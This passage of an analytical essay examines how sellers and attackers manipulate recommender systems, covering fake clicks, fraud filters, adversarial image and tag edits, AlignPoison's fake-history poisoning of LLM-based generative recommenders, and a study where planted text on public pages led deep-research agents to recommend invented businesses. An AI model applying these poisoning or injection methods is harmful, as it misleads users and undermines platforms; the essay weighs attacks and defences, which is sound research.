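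When a filter mistakes genuine clicks for fraud, it mainly harms the items those people clicked on. Suppose a new tent has 20 genuine visitors in its first week, 12 of them from one hiking club. If a filter mistakes the club for a hired group, the tent loses 60% of the evidence in its favour. A stove with 10,000 visitors would lose only 0.12% if the filter removed the same 12 people. Strict filters therefore harm small sellers the most, although these sellers also need protection from rivals who buy fake clicks.

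A company can limit the harm by giving doubtful clicks less weight instead of removing them. If it counts each one as a fifth of a click, the hiking club's 12 visits still count as 2.4. But the attacker who needed 527 fake moves then needs only 2,632, compared with 26,316 when a filter removes 98% of them.

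## What happens to a promoted item in ranking, and what the attacker can see

Fake clicks that get past the fraud filters may make an item a candidate for many users, but most of them may still never see it. According to the fourth premise, later stages drop many such items, and the attacker sees too little of the result to correct a failed attempt.

### From the candidate list to the screen

The ranker uses a richer set of features than the candidate generators (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*) and may pursue several goals at once. YouTube's large model predicts clicks, saves, dismissals and watch time, among other things. According to *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, a second, usually smaller component then uses these predictions to choose what will best serve YouTube's objective.

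Suppose a service has a million users, and fake viewers of piano lessons have made the tent review a candidate for 50,000 of them (5%). Of these, 45,000 watch piano lessons and have no interest in camping, while 5,000 also watch camping videos. The ranker scores each candidate like this:

score = P(click) × expected minutes watched after a click − 5 × P(dismiss)

For a piano viewer, the ranker predicts that the tent review has a 2% chance of a click, half a minute of watching and a 1% chance of a dismissal, so its score is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. For a camper, it predicts a 10% chance of a click, four minutes of watching and a 0.2% chance of a dismissal, so the score is 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39. If a video needs a score of at least 0.3 to be shown, only the campers can see the review. A final rule allows one camping video per feed, which excludes the review from the feeds of 3,000 campers who already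 have a better one.

| Stage | Users who could still see the tent review | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | 50,000 | 5% |
| After ranking | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| After the variety rule | 2,000 | 0.2% |

A researcher who measured the hit ratio on the candidate list would count 25 times as many users as actually see the video. The 2,000 users who do see it already like camping, so some of them might have found it without an attack.

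The final ranking rules can lower an unfamiliar item's position. In the code that X released in May 2026, posts from accounts a person follows compete with posts from strangers in a single ranking. The newsletter writer codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explains that the system lowers the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow and of repeated posts by the same author. Four of the 19 predictions in the score have negative weights, so a post likely to make readers block its author ranks lower.

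The weight given to each prediction can also vary between requests. In August 2026, Taobao's researchers described a search ranker that sets, for every search, how much a predicted click counts relative to a predicted purchase. It learns these weights from their effect on sales over four days, according to PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* (2026). A seller who can afford to fake either clicks or purchases can't work out which would help more, because the answer depends on who is searching and for what.

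However, the ranker is not an independent check on the candidate generator if both learn from the same log. Fake clicks that link the tent review to piano lessons may also teach the ranker that piano viewers click on tent reviews. But faking only one kind of action can backfire. In an example from the YouTube study, 20% of viewers click on a video and 5% both click on it and save it, so a quarter of those who click also save. If the tent review has 100 genuine clicks and 25 saves, adding 300 fake clicks without saves lowers the share of clicks that lead to saves to about 6%. YouTube's researchers have started training their models to predict such combinations of actions. An attacker could fake the saves too, but that would take more work for each account.

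The combined effect of the stages is hard to predict. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) found that interactions between the candidate generators and the ranker substantially affect the quality of recommendations. It also proved that training the generators separately can lead to results no better than random. No fixed discount therefore converts a laboratory hit ratio into the share of people who would see an item. The gap between the two may be smaller in generative recommenders that merge the stages, although Kuaishou's still used a second model to select among the generated video recommendations.

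### FAIR and the exposure of suspected sellers

A platform can also show people fewer products from a seller suspected of cheating, without proving the case or closing the shop. *FAIR* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that did this in Taobao's search. It adjusted the exposure of all suspected sellers in real time and learned from the results how strict to be. The usual method, which was to investigate sellers and then blacklist and punish offenders, covered only a small fraction of potential offenders. In a two-week live test, FAIR reduced suspected sellers' exposure and increased the platform's revenue. The published summary doesn't give the size of either effect, and the test covered search, not the recommendation feed.

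Four of the same researchers helped develop a similar system and published its results in more detail. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fraud Regulating Policy for E-Commerce via Constrained Contextual Bandits*, tested it on one of the world's largest shopping platforms, which they don't name. The platform's staff had been subtracting points by hand from suspected sellers' ranking scores. The results were unpredictable because a suspect stays on the first page whatever the penalty when a search finds few other sellers, but even a small penalty can remove the suspect completely when many others have similar scores.

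Before ranking, the new system either blocks all suspected sellers from a search or lets them all compete. The probability of blocking depends on the buyer and the search. The system learns these probabilities by trial and error, with the aim of showing as few suspected sellers as possible without reducing transactions by more than 5%.

In a test on records of 300,000 searches, the system cut suspected sellers' share of the places shown to buyers from 33.2% to 12%, and transactions fell by about 5%. Hu and colleagues report similar results from a live test. If each suspect lost the same proportion of its exposure, a seller who would otherwise have gained 100 sales by cheating would gain about 36, which could easily make the fraud unprofitable.

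The starting figure is evidence against the fourth premise, because ordinary ranking had given a third of the places to sellers the platform already suspected. Some of that exposure was probably deserved, since these sellers also made genuine sales and the list included some honest sellers by mistake. The list also took several days to update, so the system could not act against new offenders immediately.

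A platform might tolerate some manipulation because of the 5% loss of transactions. Buyers sometimes want what a suspected seller offers, and the platform loses a sale when it hides the item. It therefore has to choose how much trade to give up for fairer rankings.

### How genuine users respond

Once people see an item, their behaviour also affects its ranking. In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for Fraudulent Behaviour in E-Commerce*, Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe how large shopping sites reward products for both a high conversion rate, meaning the share of visitors who buy, and high total sales. Extra exposure can raise total sales while lowering the conversion rate.

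Suppose a seller's accounts visit a poor tent 100 times and buy it 20 times, a conversion rate of 20%. The platform then shows the tent widely. A thousand genuine shoppers visit its page, but only 10 buy it. The tent now has 30 sales from 1,100 visits, and its conversion rate has fallen to 2.7%. If rival tents convert at 5%, then to match them the seller would need to fake about 42 purchases for every further 1,000 genuine visitors, so the seller has to spend more as the promotion brings in more shoppers.

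Meanwhile, the tent's total sales rise. Ten shoppers have bought it who would otherwise never have seen it, and a ranker that rewards total sales will count those purchases in the tent's favour. Promotion also raises clicks, because people click most on whatever is at the top. Zhao, Li and colleagues note in *Impression Allocation for Combating Fraud in E-commerce Via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that products on the first few pages of search results account for most of the clicks. A system that doesn't correct for position may treat clicks the tent got from its placement as a sign of popularity.

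Fake purchases can therefore temporarily boost a product that people like once they find it. Zhao and colleagues observe that fake sales often make up a large share of a dishonest seller's total at first, and that the seller has less reason to keep faking them once genuine sales pick up. A bad product needs continued fake purchases, unless the ranker weights total sales or clicks more heavily than buyers' satisfaction.

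### How long the effect lasts

An attack is worth more if its effect lasts after the fake clicks stop. Whether it does depends partly on how the company retrains its model. Taobao's 2018 system learned from three months of shopping records. Suppose it shows the tent beside the stove only if at least 5% of the moves from the stove lead to the tent. An attacker who supplies 527 fake moves in one day can meet that condition until those moves drop out of the records three months later. After that, the tent disappears from the list unless at least 5% of genuine shoppers go on to it from the stove.

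Continuous training has no such cut-off. If each day's new data removed 5% of the attack's remaining effect, half would be gone in two weeks and 99% in three months. If new data removed only 1% a day, 40% of the effect would remain after three months. The true rate could vary widely between items, since a popular stove gets new genuine clicks every minute and an obscure one may get none for days.

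No published study appears to have followed fake-user injection through repeated retraining of a large recommender, or tested it on a continuously trained system with both candidate generation and ranking. Laboratory studies typically retrain the model once and then measure the result. In the experiment that played news videos in the background, people still received more news recommendations a week later, but the experiment changed their own histories, which the service keeps whether or not it retrains the model.

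This is a serious gap in the evidence about cost. Existing studies can't show whether a seller who pays for a thousand fake clicks is more likely to gain a few days of exposure or several months. They also can't show how often a brief promotion attracts enough genuine customers to sustain itself.

### PoisonRec and learning by trial and error

An attacker who can't predict the effect of fake users could try some, see what happens and adjust. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this without knowing how the recommender works. Four of the researchers had also worked on a defence, FAIR.

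The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The program chooses a sequence of items for each fake user to click on.
2. The fake users' clicks enter the recommender's data.
3. The program receives a reward based on how well the attack worked.
4. It makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely in the next round.

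Choosing among a million items at every click would make learning very slow, so PoisonRec arranges the items as the ends of a branching tree. A program can then pick one with about 20 left-or-right decisions. The researchers tested PoisonRec on eight common types of recommender and four datasets, and report good results on various types. This shows that an attacker with enough feedback does not need knowledge of the model.

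An attacker gets far less feedback from a live platform than in a laboratory. In the LOKI study, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Alibaba, trained their program on a simulator because reinforcement learning needs a great deal of feedback and platforms limit how often users can interact with them. Retraining a large recommender takes from a few hours to several days, and the attacker can neither start it nor find out when it happens. An attacker who checks the results before retraining finishes may abandon fake users that would have worked.

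A program that needed 1,000 rounds of one day each would take about two years and nine months. With 100 new accounts per round, it would use up 100,000 accounts. A researcher can restore the original data before every round, but on a live service the fake clicks from earlier rounds may still affect the results. The company would probably also change the recommender in that time, so some of what the program had learned would be out of date.

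Faster updates would shorten the wait. At one round an hour, 1,000 rounds would take six weeks. But an hour of data on one product contains few sales or views, so chance would have a larger effect on each reward. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) lists unstable learning and the need for a lot of data as general weaknesses of reinforcement learning attacks.

### Watching from a few accounts

The same review describes CopyAttack, a 2021 method that measures its success through "spy" users, accounts the attacker uses to check what the system recommends. On a service with personal feeds, a small number of such accounts gives a poor estimate of how many users see an item. If 0.2% of users see the tent review, as in the earlier example, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 randomly chosen accounts will see it. If a better attack doubles the share to 0.4%, the chance is still 67%. The attacker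 would most likely see nothing either way and would not know that the second attempt had worked better.

Accounts that took part in the attack are an even less reliable guide to what the public sees, because their own histories affect what they are shown. In the 2019 tests on YouTube, the attacking accounts saw the target far more often than the public did.

Companies' own experiments also make results harder for an attacker to interpret. The platform in Hu and colleagues' study split its buyers and searches into more than 30 channels, which it could use to test different systems. If a system blocks suspected sellers at random, a single observation is even less informative, because a product can vanish from one search and return in the next. Updates may also lag. In 2017, changes took a day or two to reach YouTube's lists.

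### Sellers' own traffic figures

Sellers and creators get much better feedback than spy accounts can provide, because a seller's sales and traffic figures, or a video's view count, cover everyone who saw or chose the item. If the tent review's audience doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 people on a service with a million users, its owner would probably notice at once. Experiments also affect these totals less. If one of 30 equal channels halved the video's exposure, the total would fall by less than 2%.

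Cai and colleagues write that sellers often don't know how a platform allocates exposure, but they see what they gain or lose by faking different numbers of sales and adjust the number to suit. Zhao and colleagues write that sellers usually decide whether to cheat based on their traffic over the last few days. These sellers do by hand what PoisonRec's program does. They change one number, the count of fake sales, and see the result each day.

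The data in the two studies fit this description but don't prove it. Cai and colleagues used three months of records from 50,000 sellers on a large Chinese shopping site. A neural network used 64 days of a product's history to predict whether its seller would fake any sales in the next four days. It was right 82% of the time on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. Without any information about past fake sales, it was still right 80% of the time, so ordinary sales and traffic figures help predict who will cheat. This could be because sellers react to their traffic or because habitual cheats have unusual traffic, but neither explanation would show that the cheating worked.

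The platform detected no fake sales for over 90% of the sellers in Zhao and colleagues' data on women's clothing. Some of these sellers may have faked sales without being caught, but many may have decided that it wasn't worth the cost or the risk.

Traffic figures are most useful once an attack has begun to work. A seller whose tent gets 500 extra views after 50 fake purchases can try 100 fake purchases and compare the results, but a seller whose tent gets no extra views still doesn't know which stage stopped the attack.

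Because sellers respond to what they gain, a platform can discourage cheating by changing its ranking rules. Cai and colleagues used their predictions to simulate how sellers would react to several rules. The simulated sellers cheated under all of them, but far less under two rules designed to reward honesty. However, a simpler rule that discouraged cheating less brought in more revenue than either.

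## Attacks through an item's own text, images and identifiers

Platforms let every seller change their products' titles and photographs for free, whereas a seller who fakes purchases has to pay for accounts that pass as shoppers. This is the main objection to the second and third premises. A large service's billions of genuine clicks can't dilute an edited listing the way they dilute fake purchases, and a filter that searches for fake accounts won't detect the edit because no fake accounts are involved.

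The objection is strong only if the recommender relies heavily on the listing and the seller can work out which edit will help.

### Why new items depend on their listings

Taobao's 2018 system represented a product with no history by the average of the embeddings of its side information. Suppose a new tent's side information is a category at (3, 1), a price band at (1, 1) and a shop at (2, 1). The average is (2, 1), which has a dot product of 7 with a stove at (3, 1) and 1 with a piano stool at (−1, 3). If the seller files the tent under musical instruments, a category at (−3, 4), the average becomes (0, 2), a change that might otherwise have taken a thousand fake clicks. The dot product with the piano stool rises to 6, and the one with the stove falls to 2.

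The false category matters less once shoppers have clicked on the tent along with other camping equipment, because training then gives the tent an embedding of its own, say (2, 1). If that makes up 73% of the combined embedding and the misleading average makes up the rest, the dot product with the piano stool drops to about 2.3. Taobao uses twelve types of side information, so one false entry would also move the average less than it does in this example.

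### Small changes to images

Some recommenders pass each product's picture through an image encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into an embedding. An attacker can move the embedding a long way by changing many pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual method needs gradients, which describe how the embedding would shift if each pixel became a little lighter or darker. To calculate them, the attacker needs a copy of the encoder.

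Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, altered pictures of rarely recommended products, such as socks, so that a classifier wrongly placed them in a more popular category, such as running shoes. This changed the recommendation lists on two fashion datasets. However, *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) points out that a product's category doesn't directly determine its ranking.

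Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, attacked the ranking itself. They compared three attackers:

- An insider knows every user's embedding and alters the picture to raise the product's predicted score across all users.
- An expert has the image encoder and a picture of a best-selling product, and alters the new product's picture until the encoder gives the two similar embeddings.
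- An ordinary seller pastes the best-seller into the picture, for example by showing shoes beside a popular pair of jeans with the words "match your jeans".

The expert looks for the change δ that minimises this distance:

‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(B)‖, where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Here Φ is the encoder, X is the new product's picture and B is the best-seller's picture. In the main tests ε was 32, with pixel values running from 0 to 255.

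For each of 34,244 people in a dataset of Amazon men's clothing, a first model chose 1,000 candidate products. The researchers added a new product to each list, then used a second model to rank the list using images. The table shows how often the new product reached the top five under two of these second models: VBPR, which uses a ready-made image encoder, and DVBPR, which trains its own on the shop's data.

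| Attacker | Could an outsider do this? | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Insider | No | 26.8% | 72.1% |
| Expert | Only if the encoder is public | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary seller | Yes | 0.27% | 1.8% |

The dramatic results depend on information that only the company has. So does the expert's 6.5%, because an outsider couldn't download an encoder that the shop had trained for itself. With a public encoder, the expert reached about 510 people instead of 58. The ordinary seller, with no technical knowledge, reached about 620 people under DVBPR instead of 34. But the same attack failed under DVBPR on data from Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site, where the hit ratio fell from 0.11% to 0.05%. Liu and Larson attribute the weaker results there partly to their choice of best-seller, a grey coat that the recommender ranked low.

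These figures assume that the new product is on everyone's candidate list. Shops give new products some trial places so that the products can collect clicks, but if this product got a place on only 1% of the lists, the ordinary seller's figure would fall from 620 people to about six.

Subtle changes were also much less effective than visible ones. In a smaller test on DVBPR, the expert reached 5.5% of people when ε was 32, but only 0.21% when it was 4. The older method of fooling a classifier raised the hit ratio in only five of Liu and Larson's 12 tests, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

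An attacker without access to the image encoder can estimate its gradients by trying many versions of a picture and comparing the results. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) found that this worked in the laboratory, and that it worked better when the attacker knew one item in the target users' histories. On a live shopping site, each trial would mean uploading a new picture, waiting for the system to process it and guessing the product's position from a few accounts' feeds.

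### Which edits survive an upload

Platforms usually compress and resize what people upload, which can destroy carefully chosen pixel changes. Liu and Larson tested two simple versions of this, JPEG compression and a reduced range of colours, and neither reliably stopped the attacks. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, instead imitated the full processing of a short-video app, which also rescales each upload and sometimes crops it. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could put a new video in the top 500 for 91.5% of a chosen group before this processing, but for only 0.6% after it.

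Edits that people can see survived. The researchers wrote a program that could put a caption or sticker on a video's cover, recolour or crop the cover, and add three hashtags to the title, without changing the video itself. The program tried up to 200 versions for each video and measured how each version ranked for 500 people sampled from an interest group unrelated to the video, such as gamers for a cooking video.

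On one recommender, the chosen edits moved a new video up by an average of 32 percentile points in that group's rankings. The share of the group with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. A search that used random words instead of relevant ones still gained 25.7 points, so most of the gain did not depend on the group's interests. The recommender raised the video's ranking too much in response to many kinds of visible edit.

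A real creator can't look up how a video ranks for 500 strangers, but the video still rose by 24 points when the researchers chose the edits using a surrogate model and never queried the recommender under attack. This is the best evidence for the objection, because the attacker needs only a surrogate and permission to edit a listing.

The experiment is still far from showing that such edits would succeed on YouTube. It was offline, with 19,738 videos and no later ranking stage. The top 500 was the top 2.5% of that catalogue, but the top 2.5% of a billion videos is 25 million. A new video could rise many places and still rank far too low for a candidate list of a few hundred.

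### Rewritten tags and descriptions

Recommenders that use language models may use an item's text directly. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns each item's text into an embedding, retrieves the items closest to a person's profile, and has a language model rank them. An attacker who changes an item's text can influence both its retrieval and its ranking.

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tried to promote obscure films and demote popular ones by changing their tags. Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, and leaves titles and genres alone to avoid notice. The program gives each possible tag t for film i a score:

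score(t, i) = log( P(t | target class) / P(t | original class) ) × similarity(t, i)

An attacker who wants to demote a popular film uses obscure films as the target class. Suppose a tag is four times as common among obscure films as among popular ones, and its similarity to the popular film's text is 0.5. Its score is the natural log of 4, about 1.39, multiplied by 0.5, or 0.69. A tag that is eight times as common but has a similarity of only 0.2 scores 0.42, so the program ranks the first tag higher.

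The test used a small part of MovieLens, with 365 users and 3,079 films. Changing one tag per film lowered a measure of the recommended films' popularity by about 2%. But a measure of how many obscure films the system recommended also fell, from 0.0073 to 0.0046, which was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. When the program drew tags from one pool for the whole catalogue instead of choosing them from similar films, popular films gained.

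Nazary and colleagues suggest having a language model write the missing tags and descriptions as a partial defence, but their figures give little support for this. With the generated text in place, the attack lowered the popularity measure by about 32%, a much larger effect than without it.

Poison-RAG is weak evidence either way about what sellers can do, because its attacker edits tags throughout the catalogue, while a seller can normally edit only their own listings. The edited tags include those of films people have already watched, which the system uses to build their profiles, so the attack may have changed the profiles as well as the films. Wang and colleagues edited one video at a time, which is closer to a seller's position, and found that a few hashtags or a caption alone moved a new video up by 15 to 20 points. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based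 Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) also reports that carefully designed changes to an item's text can alter recommendations, and calls for platforms to check where such text comes from.

### AlignPoison and generative recommenders

Semantic IDs come from an item's content, so a seller might try to edit a listing to give the item a code close to a popular item's. The AlignPoison study by Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, tests whether generative recommenders, a newer design, resist ordinary data poisoning. Its attack adds fake user histories and leaves every listing and code unchanged, so it needs fake accounts and isn't evidence that editing a listing would work.

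The attacker wants people who have just looked at a popular anchor item to see an obscure target item next. The attacker can add a limited number of fake histories, see the whole catalogue, and submit any history to the recommender and get back its top recommendations. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the method that turns items into codes, the popularity figures or real users' histories.

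Each fake history has up to two ordinary items, then the anchor, then the target. On a dataset of industrial products, with fake histories making up 1% of the training data, random histories that ended in the target raised its hit ratio by only 0.1 percentage points. Putting the anchor just before the target raised it by 43.3 points.

AlignPoison improves on this by choosing the opening items, or prefix, more carefully. A good prefix Q is one that many people's histories contain and after which the model already tends to recommend the anchor. The attacker estimates both from the recommender's answers:

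U(Q) = φ(r(Q))ᵃ × pop(Q)ᵇ

Here r(Q) is the anchor's position in the list the model returns for Q, φ is a function that gives better positions higher values, and pop(Q) measures how often the prefix's items appear in the lists the attacker has collected. The exponents a and b set the importance of each part. The attacker then divides the fake histories among the prefixes in proportion to exp(U(Q)/α). If α is 0.5 and two prefixes have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the first gets 73% of the histories and the second 27%. A larger α spreads the histories more evenly.

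The researchers tested the attack on two sets of Amazon products and on MicroLens, a set of short videos. Each set had fewer than 40,000 training interactions. The recommender used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The targets came from the least popular fifth of items, and the anchors were the 20 most popular. The table shows the rise in the target's top-ten hit ratio, in percentage points, counting only histories that end with the anchor.

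| Dataset | Random prefixes, 0.5% fake | AlignPoison, 0.5% fake | Random prefixes, 1% fake | AlignPoison, 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

In one example, a customer had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper. The clean model's 50 recommendations did not include a metal hose clamp that the poisoned model ranked first. For histories that didn't end with an anchor, accuracy stayed about the same, with a small drop on MicroLens, so a company that monitored only overall quality might not notice the attack.

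These results are good evidence that generating semantic IDs doesn't prevent poisoning on its own. They also suggest that keeping the model secret is only a modest obstacle. On the office products with 1% fake histories, an attacker who learned nothing about the model did almost as well as AlignPoison. Where learning about the model did help, it took few queries. On MicroLens with 0.5% fake histories, 100 queries gave a gain of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 when the attacker checked every candidate prefix. On a video app, an outsider could make such short queries by having accounts watch one or two videos each. Finding the anchor's position would be harder, because a feed shows only a few recommendations at a time.

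Scale is a more serious obstacle. The MicroLens anchors each appeared only about 300 to 500 times in the genuine data, while a top video on a large service has millions of views.

The tests left out other obstacles too. A detector published in 2015 caught at most 1.2% of the fake users when set to flag 1% of genuine ones, which is hardly better than chance. But the researchers didn't try a group detector like Alibaba's, even though every fake history for a given target ends with the same two items. They also used no separate ranking stage and measured the effect without later retraining on new genuine data. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments did not target a deployed service or real users.

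### Edits to pages that research agents read

A research agent is a program that answers a question by searching the web and writing a report, which may recommend products. It can take in new text without retraining, so an attacker only needs to edit a page it reads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on three open-source agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They found that the agents often retrieved the same Reddit threads and other public pages for many differently worded questions. They then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search result for one such page.

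The agents retrieved the page in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs named the made-up entity. One report recommended a non-existent Mexican restaurant in Austin. The researchers intercepted the agents' search results instead of editing the real web, and for the same reason they did not attack commercial agents. Public posts and similar pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's, so the two companies' exposure to this attack may differ greatly.

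### Defences

Re-encoding images takes little compute and happens anyway, but it works only against changes that people can't see. Researchers have also built programs that reconstruct a clean version of a suspicious picture. In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), this reconstruction removed 86–95% of the TAaMR attack's effect on predicted scores.

Moderators can remove a false category or a misleading caption, but a large shop has too many listings for people to check every picture. Some edits are also hard to call false. For example, a seller may photograph shoes on a model wearing best-selling jeans to fool the encoder, or simply because it makes a good photograph.

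Liu and Larson propose that shops stop sellers from changing a product's picture once the product has begun to collect interactions. This would prevent a seller from collecting interactions with an accurate picture and then swapping in a manipulated one. But a seller could still upload a manipulated picture at the start, when the system relies on the picture most. The rule would also stop honest sellers from replacing a bad photograph.

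Training a recommender to ignore manipulated listings can make its rankings worse. Two such methods in Wang and colleagues' study cut the average rise of an edited video from 29 points to about 16, but lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by about 13%. A version that penalised any rise after an edit did more harm, lowering honest creators' videos by 40 points when the creators repeated their own title on the cover.

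Wang and colleagues got better results by relying on material that is harder to fake. Their system ranks a new video mainly by its frames, with any text blurred out, and lets the cover and title adjust the result only slightly:

embedding = v + γ × g × c

Here v comes from the video's frames and c from its cover and title. The length of c is at most 1, and g, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the cover and title match the frames. Because the user's embedding has a length of 1, the cover and title can't move the score more than γ from what the frames alone would give. If the frames alone give 0.40 and γ is 0.02, the final score is between 0.38 and 0.42 whatever cover and title the creator chooses.

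With that setting, the attack's average gain fell from 29.2 points to 5.4. The system also placed the right new video in its top 100 in 17.0% of cases, up from 11.3%, and overall ranking quality fell by only 4%. On a second dataset, the system was just as robust but no better at finding new videos. A creator can still cheat by copying someone else's footage. Replacing half of a video with clips popular in the target group raised the video by about 24 points but also changed what viewers would see.

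People's genuine behaviour also limits these attacks. When Wang and colleagues' undefended recommender also used embeddings learned from people's histories with established videos, the edited new item gained 19.3 points instead of 32. Once people see an item, their reactions count too. A misleading listing may get a new item shown at first, but the item needs genuine interest to keep its place.

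## Paid manipulation of real platforms and what it achieves

People openly sell fake views, likes and accounts for almost every large platform. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that outsiders can rarely influence a large recommender, unless crude methods work better than laboratory studies suggest or the buyers want something other than influence over its recommendations.

Suppose the owner of the tent review buys 10,000 fake views. The counter under the video rises by 10,000, which anyone can check. The recommender may or may not then show the review to more genuine users, and the owner may or may not earn more than the views cost. Each of these results can happen without the others. A company can leave doubtful views out of its training data and still display them on the counter, or delete views from the counter weeks after the model has learned from them. A higher view count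 is therefore not evidence that the recommender has changed what it shows genuine users.

### The price of an account

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Dealers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the dealers' daily prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

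The average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average by platform was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

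Accounts registered in Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and SIM buyers have to show photo identification. On Facebook, a campaign can often use accounts from a cheaper country, since most users can't tell that an account posting about American politics comes from Russia. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign needs accounts with local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

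The team's attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large dealer and over 90% of the time with another.

These prices give a rough cost for the attacks in the earlier Taobao examples. The small campaign below uses 527 accounts, each making one fake move from the stove to the tent. The large one uses 500,000 accounts, or 0.05% of a billion users. The table assumes that dealers charge for failures and that, except in the last row, the shop's verifications cost the same as Amazon's.

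| Assumption | 527 accounts | 500,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents each, and all of them work | $63 | $60,000 |
| 12 cents each, but a filter removes half | $126 | $120,000 |
| 12 cents each, but only 21% of verifications work | $301 | $286,000 |
| $4.93 each, because the shop accepts only Japanese numbers | $2,598 | $2.5 million |

If the small campaign brought 100 extra sales at a profit of $10 each, that profit would cover the cost of its accounts in every case except the Japanese one. The price of accounts alone therefore deters few sellers. A state could afford the large campaign, but a seller promoting one tent could not.

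Besides the cost of registering accounts, the attacker has to operate them, replace those that the company closes and, on some services, pay for subscriptions.

### What bought engagement costs and how much survives

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement almost every year since 2019 to see what platforms do about it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the centre bought engagement for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

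The team puts the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per like, view, comment or share. It gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The low price is still plausible, because €10 bought 156,000 views on X. An earlier study cited by the University of Cambridge found that €10 bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical post, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view.

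Views are cheap partly because they take so little work to produce, and for the same reason they may have little influence on a recommender. In one phase of its training, for example, Kuaishou gives positive credit only to unusually long plays. Someone who buys views, the cheapest product, may greatly raise a video's view count without giving the model any evidence in the video's favour.

The team checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement over four weeks. The table also shows what a ready-made fake account cost.

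| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts removed | Engagement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 30% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 17% or 32% |

(The researchers give two different figures for engagement on TikTok.)

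On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. But closing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte closed nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky closed more than half but left all of it.

Removing accounts also adds little to the cost when replacements are cheap. If accounts bought at these prices survived at the same rates, one still open after five weeks would cost 7 cents on X (1.3 / 0.18), 1 cent on Instagram and almost €18 on VKontakte. X's removals would multiply the cost more than fivefold, but only from 1.3 cents to 7 cents.

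The dealers delivered about 76% of the orders within three days, down from 96% in 2024. A recommender that trains continuously may therefore learn from fake likes before the company removes them, unless the company kept them out of training from the start, which outsiders can't check.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues scored the platforms on seven criteria, including how well they block new accounts, how fast purchased engagement arrives and how much of it they remove. None of the criteria measures whether more real people saw the posts. The results are strong evidence that engagement counts are cheap to inflate, but not that recommendations changed.

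### Advertising as a cheaper way to reach people

The same team also used fake advertiser accounts to buy €130 of advertisements on five platforms. The advertisements received 206,234 views and 200 likes. A thousand views cost about 63 cents, roughly ten times the price of a thousand fake views on X. The platforms chose who saw the advertisements, so most of the viewers were probably real, but fewer than one in a thousand views led to a like.

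At that price, 10,000 advertising views would cost about €6, whereas in the Taobao example the accounts alone cost $63 and at most 10,000 shoppers would see the tent. A recommendation beside a stove is worth more than a view on a social app because the shopper is already looking at camping equipment. Even so, a seller who can advertise openly has little reason to pay for an uncertain attack, unless the platform bans the product, the product is too poor to advertise profitably, or people trust recommendations more than advertisements.

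### What removal figures leave out

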